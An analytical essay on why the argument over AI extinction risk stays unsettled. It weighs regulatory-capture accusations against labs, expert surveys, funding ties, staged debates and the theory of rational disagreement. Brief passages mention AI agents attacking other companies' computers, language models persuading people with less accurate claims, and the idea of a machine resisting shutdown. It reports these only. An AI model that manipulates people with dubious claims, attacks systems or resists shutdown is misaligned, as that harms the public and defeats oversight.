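Critics who think the warnings serve AI companies explain this in several ways. The warnings may work as advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to do useful work. They may distract people from harms that AI is already causing. Or they may help the companies get regulations that suit them.

The last of these is the charge of regulatory capture. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the strict meaning, in which a company that can't repeal a law takes control of the officials who enforce it. Its example is America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. In arguments about AI, people usually use the term more loosely, to mean that big companies ask for rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

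Marc Andreessen questioned his opponents' motives in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) by comparing them to the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol wicked, while bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. That goes too far, since by the same reasoning we should distrust every salaried fire inspector. It would also count against Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI.

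In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This was a claim about what Anthropic's leaders privately intended, and he gave readers little to check it against. In November 2026 he called Dario Amodei's new plan regulatory capture too, but this time he gave a reason. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories. Sacks wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models, and that they don't work for the many small custom models that other businesses are building.

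This is a much better argument, because anyone can test it against the text of a bill. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The argument therefore depends on which companies the rules cover. In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats a model as a frontier system if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks thinks this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He may well be right if the threshold stays fixed, because computing gets cheaper, but legislators could raise it over time or exempt small firms. VandeHei and Allen also give the safety advocates' reply, that small models can be dangerous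 too, especially if users can download and alter them. None of this depends on why Amodei proposed the rules, or on what Sacks, who is also a technology investor, stands to gain by opposing them.

People can worry about regulatory capture without doubting anyone's sincerity. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants the government to regulate AI but not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Both arguments are about what a policy does, which is easier to establish than what its supporters secretly want.

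Sacks also had a simpler answer to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks told the laboratories to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This is a circumstantial ad hominem, and a fair one, because people who say they are frightened should act like it. The companies can reply that whoever slows down alone gets overtaken. Amodei has since said that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, which counts for something but is a small step for a company that talks about extinction.

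### Alexander's three lines of evidence

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers these charges together and concludes that "all of these stories are clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

To support the claim about outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the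 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and has put the chance of destruction between 10 and 50 per cent.

Frightened researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. Grace addresses this worry about the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15 per cent of the researchers she contacted took part, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Most tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. So committed doomers can't have produced that median by responding in large numbers.

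Grace also answers the suspicion that she shaped the survey to please her funders. She says money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then reintroduce it. That may be true, but readers have to take her word about her own incentives. Her comparison of the less interested respondents is more convincing, because others can repeat it with the data.

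A rival survey makes the researchers look much calmer. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024, 77 per cent of them from universities or research organisations. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3.4 per cent of those who answered mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that Grace's survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if they could foresee the future. Grace complains that they got a lower response rate. (They report 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 are about 4 per cent of those they invited.)

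The two results are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe one day, be certain that criminals are misusing AI now, and name the misuse when asked for a concern. Together the surveys suggest that many researchers won't dismiss extinction when asked about it, but that few think of it first. This refutes the idea that only people with something to sell take the danger seriously. It doesn't support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, which would require comparing the two groups. O'Donovan and colleagues compared them on one point and found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much, which counts somewhat against the idea that company money produces the fear.

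Alexander's second line of evidence is mostly about Amodei, who was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he talked on a podcast about getting rival organisations to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. It's hard to believe that Amodei invented this fear in 2013 to sell a product a decade later.

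The same history is less helpful to OpenAI. Hedley recalled that its president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on superintelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind, as people should when the evidence changes, but Amodei's record isn't evidence of Brockman's sincerity.

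Even for Amodei, an early and sincere belief doesn't rule out capture. A man can fear AI for 13 years and still prefer the rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. Andreessen's comparison allows for this, since the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

The claim that such plots would be dumb is somewhat persuasive. Advertising through warnings invites the government to shut the company down, and Amodei has suggested giving the government power to block training and releases. But companies sometimes have dumb plans, and the warnings have done them little harm so far. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

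So Alexander has a strong case against the theory that the companies made up the danger, but a weaker one against the theory that they exploit a danger they believe in. None of his evidence could show that they are right about the danger. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, the media scholar and critic David Karpf (2026) accepts that insiders sincerely believe their warnings, which he says aren't just marketing hype, but he argues that their belief gives the rest of us no reason to share it. That is slightly too strict, because people who work with unreleased models may know something we don't, but it's a better position than calling them liars.

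Alexander partly falls into the habit he criticises when he mentions in brackets that LeCun, the only one of the three winners who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks company money makes people preach doom, but it gives no reason to think LeCun is wrong.

### A few rich donors

Critics also say, largely correctly, that a handful of donors pay for the safety movement. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has probably been the movement's biggest funder. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes it hard to say where their financial interests lie.

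People should consider funding when they judge how many independent sources support a view. Ten groups that depend on one donor aren't ten independent sources, even if everyone in them is honest, because the donor chose whom to support. The funding is irrelevant to whether a paper from one of those groups is correct.

A reader of Human Progress, a newsletter optimistic about technology, asked what would look different if the AI risk movement mainly wanted status, money and influence. We would expect predictions of catastrophe, calls for global regulation and a growing number of think tanks, which is roughly what we see. The reader conceded that this doesn't prove bad faith. It's barely evidence of it, since sincerely frightened people would do the same things.

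It is more useful to look for behaviour that fits sincere belief but not greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have gained the right to his shares. Coxon also wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If the warnings were a sales pitch, you would expect executives to sound more afraid in public than in private. This is only one man's testimony, but he gave up shares to give it.

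### Is it a cult?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accuse the movement of being an ideology. In a 2024 article they grouped seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these involve using technology to overcome human limits or to secure a vast future for our descendants. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that these outlooks drive both the race to build general AI and the fear of it.

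Gebru and Torres trace ideas about artificial general intelligence back to eugenics. Dismissing the danger because of that ancestry is a plain case of the genetic fallacy. But they also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers need to know what a product is for before they can say whether it is safe. Readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about eugenics, and many doomers would agree with it.

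*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the rationalist community from which many doomers come. It begins with a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser told nearly 500 people that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". It then describes workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths.

The sect is no evidence about the hundreds of people who merely know the same songs. Duncan's better point is that the community's alumni now ask for public trust, and that friendships, funding and love affairs connect the organisations they work for. When people ask for trust, it's fair to look at who they are and whether they would contradict their friends. In a tight social circle, one person's mistake can spread until it seems like a consensus.

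Karpf says that practically the entire AI safety community is also part of the rationalist community. Even if he is right about people who work on AI safety, Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers is evidence against the conclusion that only a cult worries about AI risk. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about the subject still put the risk at 5 per cent.

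Critics' charges can also contradict each other. A person can't sincerely believe that an apocalypse is coming and also have made it up to sell software. Sacks has called Anthropic's warnings a strategy, and he also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He could mean that cynics are exploiting frightened people, but then he needs to say who the cynics are and who is frightened.

### Money behind the backlash

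Doomers make similar accusations. Tyler Johnston, whose case that industry insiders amplified the backlash after Coxon's resignation came up earlier, founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston connects many of the busiest accounts to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and to advocacy groups such as Leading the Future. (Such groups also spend money on elections, which raises other questions.)

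Johnston is a campaigner, so readers have reason to look for what he left out. He picked accounts that were already pushing the attacks, so he can't say what share of all criticism comes from the industry. A sudden rise in posts after the biggest AI story of the year isn't much evidence of coordination, since people who had never met would also have started posting that week. He admits that some of the busiest critics have no known ties to the industry and that a few are on the left. But the connections he describes are matters of fact, and his campaigning doesn't make them false.

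He concludes that the accusation of running a bought campaign applies as much to the accusers as to their targets. This is a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it is a *tu quoque* when used to defend the safety groups, because it doesn't answer questions about their own funding.

The charge that optimists are protecting their investments needs the same treatment. Andreessen's investment in a company is a good reason to discount his word on how safe its products are, but not to ignore his argument that regulation protects large firms. Self-interest could explain the finding that researchers in firms are more likely to say the public worries too much. But they may also know more about AI, or worried people may have avoided those jobs.

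### What each side should disclose

People who argue about AI in public should disclose whatever a reasonable listener would want to know before taking their word for something. Employees and former employees should disclose their shares and any agreement that limits what they can say. A safety group should name its main donors and say whether those donors have invested in AI companies. The same standard applies to investors with podcasts and to advocacy groups that oppose regulation. Johnston describes one such group, Alliance for the Future, as funded by "dark money", meaning the public can't see who its donors are. If a company drafts a bill, both the company and the legislator who introduces it should say so.

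Journalists can help by mentioning financial ties on both sides. A journalist who calls one guest "an industry-funded critic" and the other "an AI safety expert" has taken sides if a billionaire pays the expert's salary.

Disclosure alone has a disappointing record. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, and they did worse than people whose advisers had not disclosed the incentive.

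The estimators would have estimated more accurately if they had looked at the jar for longer. Similarly, a company that says its model is safe should disclose its financial interest, but it would help the public more by publishing its safety tests or letting people with no stake in the company repeat them.

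## Do staged debates favour the truth, and must anyone accept one?

A staged debate is a live contest before an audience, who often vote before and after it. Debates can favour the truth when the audience can check the speakers' claims, but audiences for debates about AI risk mostly can't, so the winner may just be the better debater. Nobody therefore has to accept a challenge to debate. But people whose claims influence the public owe their critics an answer somewhere, and declining a debate can still be a mistake.

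### The Munk Debate

The best-known debate on AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, before a paying audience at Roy Thomson Hall. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Each speaker had a six-minute opening and a brief rebuttal, and then all four talked for about 40 minutes before closing statements.

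According to infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*, Tegmark argued that an AI could research deadlier bioweapons or ways to make itself more intelligent. Bengio emphasised people who would use AI maliciously. LeCun answered that "there's many more good guys who can use the same, more powerful AI". Mitchell called it a fallacy to think a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still lack a common-sense understanding of them.

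A standard reply to Mitchell is that a machine could understand what people want and not care. A reader of von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed their chance to make this reply. They would have had more time to think of it in a written exchange.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Then the voting system failed. A result of 61 to 39 appeared on the screen at the end of the evening, moderator Rudyard Griffiths asked for a show of hands, and the organisers collected votes by email. Their final count was 64 to 36, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Von Wendt, who had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, counted the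 raised hands he could see in the video and found almost a tie.

### What a three-point swing means

Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains votes, so Bengio and Tegmark lost although nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with them. Munk Debates (2023) also summarised a news report as finding that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This confuses the net change with the number of people who switched. A fall from 67 to 64 percent could mean that 3 people in every 100 left Bengio's side and nobody joined it, or that 20 left and 17 joined, in which case 37 changed their minds.

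The rule also favours the side that starts with fewer supporters, because it has more people to win over. Suppose the two teams were equally persuasive, and one person in eleven on each side switched. About six of the 67 supporters would leave and three opponents would join, making 64. So the official result is what we'd expect from two equally persuasive teams.

Even that may be reading too much into it, since nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people answered the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who vote afterwards may be the ones who felt most strongly.

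One reader of von Wendt's post wondered whether the audience had understood the motion when they first voted, because the speakers didn't explain what an existential risk was until partway through. Someone uneasy about AI might have voted yes, then switched to no on learning that the motion was about extinction, without changing their opinion of AI.

Munk audiences have moved much further on other subjects. Across 33 debates from 2008 to November 2026, the median swing was six points. The largest was 28 points, which happened twice, including in 2013, when the audience moved towards the motion that men are obsolete. Steven Pinker's Munk debate against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton moved the vote by two points. The counting had also gone wrong before 2023. In 2018 the organisers announced that Steve Bannon had won the audience over to populism, then admitted the next day that there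 had been no net change.

### Talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark about the danger, listed five ways in which the speakers talked past each other:

- They disagreed about whether to count people's efforts to prevent a disaster. LeCun saw no existential threat because engineers will solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the threat so that engineers would solve it. Two people could disagree in the same way about whether fire threatens a city that has a good fire brigade.
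- They drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The motion mentioned neither. A giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still be an existential threat.
- They made real arguments in ways that also signalled whose side a sensible person should be on.
- They slid into policy. Byrnes thought the risk was very large but was weakly against a ban on training big models, so he could see that the two questions were separate.
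- Mitchell argued in both her opening and her closing statement that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which has no bearing on whether the motion is true.

Byrnes also tried to identify what the disagreement depended on. LeCun believes he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, and Byrnes thinks the design would fail for technical reasons. Byrnes would have started by asking Mitchell how anyone can be 99 per cent sure that AI is more than 30 years away from some ability. Four people debating a broader motion for 40 minutes were unlikely to get far with either question.

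Byrnes admits that he is partisan, and listeners on the other side had their own complaints. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the case for an existential threat largely speculative. They objected that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI could cause human extinction. It is fair to ask for one, but hard to give one in a six-minute speech.

Even attentive listeners can misunderstand a speaker. Von Wendt, who had the recording and sympathised with Bengio, first reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. A reader who wants to know what the four speakers think might do better with the interviews that Griffiths (2023) recorded with each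 of them before the debate.

### Doom Debates and other stages

Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* avoids some of these problems by giving one guest at a time a long conversation. Its guests have included the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt and the Turing Award winner Moshe Vardi. But it isn't a neutral forum, and Shapira doesn't pretend that it is. In an appeal for donations, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he describes its mission as lowering P(doom) through high-quality debate. He wants everyone to be expected to have a thoughtful position on extinction, ideally one that doesn't dismiss the chance as meaningless or below 1 per cent. LeCun's estimate wouldn't meet that ideal, even if he had arrived at it thoughtfully.

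Listeners should allow for Shapira's control over the programme as well as his view, since he chooses the guests, argues against them and publishes the result. He reports more than 20,000 hours of viewing a month on YouTube. The show is almost entirely viewer-funded, as he says, but one viewer gave $150,000 of the roughly $200,000 or more it has raised. Shapira takes no income from it.

He also debates in front of crowds. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, he defended three claims against a series of challengers (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*). He argued that godlike AI is coming soon, that nobody will make the first such systems share human goals, and that the outcome would be lethal even if somebody did. The audience voted on when to replace each challenger. Such a vote can show that people have heard enough from a challenger, but not whether the challenger was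 wrong or just dull.

A debate in Dallas that September took place before a very different crowd, at an event for the American right. Joe Allen, of Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, appeared with the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) quotes Allen calling a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. AI agents had in fact attacked other companies' computers. By comparing them to immigrants, Allen told a crowd already worried about immigration how to feel about the attacks, but he didn't help them judge how dangerous the agents were.

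Good before-and-after figures on AI risk are scarce. The most detailed come from an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. It wasn't quite a debate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

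The average hides a difference between newcomers and experts. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered it and nobody raised it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten people are too few to show that experts were moving the other way. But if newcomers generally move most, they also decide most debates scored by the change in votes, which gives debaters a reason to aim their arguments at the people who know least.

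The newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Hearing one fluent speaker on an unfamiliar subject could equally produce that link. No comparison group heard an equally fluent critic, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

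Debates may hardly change the minds of people who already know the subject or have already chosen a side. Caroline Le Pennec and Vincent Pons studied 56 televised debates before elections in several countries and found no effect on how people decided to vote. AI risk is newer to most voters than their political parties are, so debates about it could have a larger effect, at least for a while.

### What wins a debate

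*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang et al., 2016) analysed transcripts of 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which teams argue for and against a motion and the audience votes twice. It identified each team's main talking points from its opening statements, then tracked which team used them during the discussion. The winners tended to address their opponents' points, while the losers kept promoting their own. A computer using patterns like this could pick the winner a little under two-thirds of the time.

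This is mildly encouraging, because audiences seem to reward answering your opponent, which is part of arguing in good faith. But the correlation can't show that engaging with the other side caused teams to win, since a team with a stronger case may also find it easier to engage. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues had no independent measure of which team was right, so their results can't show whether debates favour the truth.

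Competitive debaters learn to win from either side, since organisers usually tell them which side to take. Their skill must therefore work for false conclusions as well as true ones. AI systems now have this skill too. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Winning over an audience is not good evidence of being right, because people can instruct an AI to argue for false conclusions too.

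An earlier experiment suggests where this ability comes from. *This House Debates AI* matched Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written debates, each judged by five people. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time. The judges generally gave it higher marks than the humans for clarity, confidence, formality and similar qualities, but about the same for most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. They also tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued for it.

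More persuasive arguments can be less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their answers with facts, or what sounded like facts, and few people stop a conversation to check each one. The same method probably works sometimes for human speakers in staged debates.

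### Debates with a right answer

The best evidence that debate can favour the truth comes from AI safety researchers, who study it as a way for people to supervise machines that know more than they do. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two skilled human debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations from it. The judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

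In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with language models as the debaters. Human judges got 88 per cent of the answers right, compared with 60 per cent without help, and they were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The setup was very different from that of the research on political persuasion, which this result seems to contradict. Each debater arguing for a wrong answer faced an equally skilled opponent who knew the same story, and the judge could see which quotations really appeared in it.

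Some of this could help people organise public debates. Listening to two opposed experts is probably safer than listening to one, which favours the Munk format over a solo lecture by either side. Requiring speakers to show their sources and giving the audience time to read them would also help. But no hidden story contains the answer to whether AI will cause human extinction. Checking sources can expose a misquoted survey, but it can't show who is right about a machine that nobody has built.

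### Must you turn up?

John Stuart Mill probably offers the strongest reason to face your opponents. In *On Liberty* he wrote that you must hear their arguments from people who "actually believe them" and will do their utmost for them, not just from your own teachers, who will present them in their own way and add refutations. Someone who has learned about AI risk only from its critics may never have met the argument that a machine could resist being switched off without any lust for power. The critics, in turn, may seem to have no arguments beyond a dislike of science fiction if you have heard about them only from doomers.

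Mill's demand is about what people should hear, though, and a reader can meet it by reading a book by each side. It doesn't require any particular author to debate on stage. Pinker turned down Scott Alexander's challenge because he thinks formal debates reward showmanship, but he answered Alexander at length in writing. Anyone who read both men got each case from someone who believed it.

Accepting every challenge would also take an absurd amount of time. If 20 people each ask for a two-hour debate that takes ten hours to prepare, accepting them all takes 240 hours, or six working weeks. A rule that required this would most burden the people with the most challengers, leaving them little time to find anything out. It would also reward whoever can make the most claims per minute. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop in the 1990s, after a creationist who made so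 many bad arguments that a biologist couldn't answer them all in the time available.

Another objection to debating is that the invitation itself can mislead people. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence* (2019), distinguishes evidence about a subject from higher-order evidence, which is about whom to believe on it. When a university or a respected broadcaster gives somebody a platform, it tells the audience that this person is worth hearing. An opponent can rebut the speaker's arguments without removing that impression, and may strengthen it by treating the speaker as a worthy opponent. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a similar reason, learned from Stephen Jay Gould, for refusing to debate creationists: they could lose the debate and still get the respectability they wanted.

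Levy's point is a good reason not to debate people who otherwise have little claim to be heard, but a much weaker reason to avoid most of the well-known people in the AI debate. Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and neither gained much standing from appearing with the other. A staged debate can still mislead an audience about a speaker's expertise. A poster naming Pinker and Alexander, for example, might suggest that they are leading authorities on AI.

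A refusal also affects what people think, because some of the audience will conclude that the absent person is afraid of losing. Levy's argument gives no reason to expect that impression to be more accurate than the one an invitation creates. We also can't use his argument to decide whom to exclude, because we first need some other reason to think that a person isn't credible. In a dispute like this one, each side is tempted to use the other's conclusions as that reason.

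### The empty chair

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested what happens when one side stays away. *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019) reports their six online experiments with 1,773 people, mostly about vaccination. Participants first said how they felt about vaccination and whether they intended to get vaccinated, then followed a discussion in which someone spread misinformation about it. Some heard no reply, while others heard an advocate for science correct the facts, expose the speaker's rhetorical tricks (such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe) or do both. All participants then answered the same questions again.

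Attitudes and intentions suffered most when nobody replied. Correcting the facts and exposing the tricks each helped, but Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that doing both worked better than doing one. They found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among groups they had thought might react badly, such as American conservatives. Because replies generally reduced the damage without undoing all of it, Schmid and Betsch advise turning up unless a refusal would get the whole event cancelled, in which case nobody would hear the misinformation.

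These results apply only partly to AI risk, because experts disagree about it. Schmid and Betsch could call a rebuttal effective when it moved people back towards well-established science, but nobody has an established figure for the chance that AI causes extinction. The researchers in Katja Grace's surveys didn't agree on one. If an experiment found that a reply to Soares lowered an audience's estimates, we would know that the reply was persuasive, but not whether it had made the estimates more accurate. Doomers and their critics can also each cast the other side as the deniers, and if they do, both will read Schmid and Betsch's paper as advice to rebut their opponents.

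Their finding about silence probably does carry over, because it seems to depend more on how audiences respond to an unanswered speaker than on who is right. A doomer and a critic should each gain when the other doesn't attend. So each has a practical reason to attend an event that will go ahead anyway, particularly if the audience, like Kestin and Soares's newcomers, is new to the subject.

Some claims within the dispute also look much more like the ones in the experiments. Surveys show that a guest is wrong to say that no serious researcher worries about extinction, or that every serious researcher does. A guest who insists that AI can't do something it did last month is also wrong. An opponent can correct these claims in a sentence, and has good reason to expect the correction to help. But it would be a mistake to call someone a denier for getting one fact wrong and holding an unpopular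 view about the future.

### Owing an answer, not an appearance

Whether someone ought to reply depends mostly on how many people rely on what they say and what might happen if they are wrong. A bestselling author who tells readers to stop worrying about AI, or to expect to die from it, should answer the best objections to that advice. A student who posts an opinion to 50 followers can ignore a challenge from a podcaster without explaining why.

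A person who has a duty to answer an objection can do so in writing, and doesn't have to do it again for every new challenger who repeats it. A link to the earlier answer is enough if it actually answers the objection. A critic whose strongest opponent is also the most unpleasant can respond to the argument without agreeing to meet the opponent.

A challenger can publish a rebuttal without waiting for the other person to appear. Shapira does this on his show, where he criticises public claims whether or not the people who made them accept his invitation. His targets have included the investor Ben Horowitz and the physicist Roger Penrose. This is fair to someone who declines, as long as the rebuttal quotes them accurately and doesn't treat the refusal as a confession. Someone who is right may still turn down a debate because they are busy, debate badly or think the format is silly.

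## Why has so much argument not settled the matter, and what narrows the gap?

People haven't settled the argument about AI risk mainly because they start with very different estimates of the chance of extinction and disagree about what evidence should change those estimates. Evidence that worries a critic usually worries a doomer too, so it can raise both their estimates without narrowing the gap. Some ways of arguing help opponents find exactly where they disagree, and a few have led to agreement about policy and the next few years. None seems to have brought the two sides' estimates of extinction close together.

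### Why ideal reasoners would agree

In his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two ideal reasoners who start with the same probabilities, known as a common prior, then learn different things and update correctly. He proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the two figures must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each has to know the other's figure, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

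Two people can reach agreement without sharing their evidence. Say two engineers both give a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. Each privately runs a test that comes out badly 80 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. One gets a bad result and goes up to 80 per cent, while the other gets a good result and goes down to 20. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, and both engineers return to 50 per cent.

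The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people who keep telling each other their revised estimates will agree after finitely many rounds, provided there are only finitely many things they could have learned. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of messages they need to reach approximate agreement needn't grow with how much they know. So ideal reasoners could probably have settled their disagreements about AI risk quickly.

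Real disputants don't meet the assumptions, especially that of a common prior. Suppose one engineer had started at 20 per cent and the other at 0.12 per cent (the typical estimates of two groups of forecasters in 2023). They could still infer each other's test results, and the results would still cancel, but each engineer would return to their starting estimate, even though neither had made a mistake or hidden anything. Real people also calculate badly, and a P(doom) announced on a podcast may be a guess or a pose, so listeners can learn little from it about what the speaker knows.

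Tyler Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2004 that most people who keep disagreeing are deceiving themselves about how much better they reason than everyone else. That is plausible for many disagreements. But the argument depends on rational people sharing the same starting beliefs, and it's hard to say what the right starting beliefs are about a machine that nobody has built.

### When an equal disagrees with you

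Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, meaning someone as well informed about a question and as good at judging it. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Adam Elga argued the same year that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Views like these are called conciliatory.

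Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in 2005, arguing that a peer's misjudgment of the evidence is no reason to give up a conclusion the evidence really supports. He later allowed that a peer's opinion counts for something, alongside the original evidence. Kelly is surely right that two people can't make a bad argument good by compromising. But his advice is hard to follow, because people who have misjudged the evidence feel just as sure that they got it right.

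Conciliation also has a practical problem, because there is more than one way to calculate "halfway". The ordinary average of 0.12 and 20 per cent is about 10 per cent. Averaging the odds geometrically, which treats a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent as a large one, gives 1.7 per cent. A government might respond quite differently to those two numbers.

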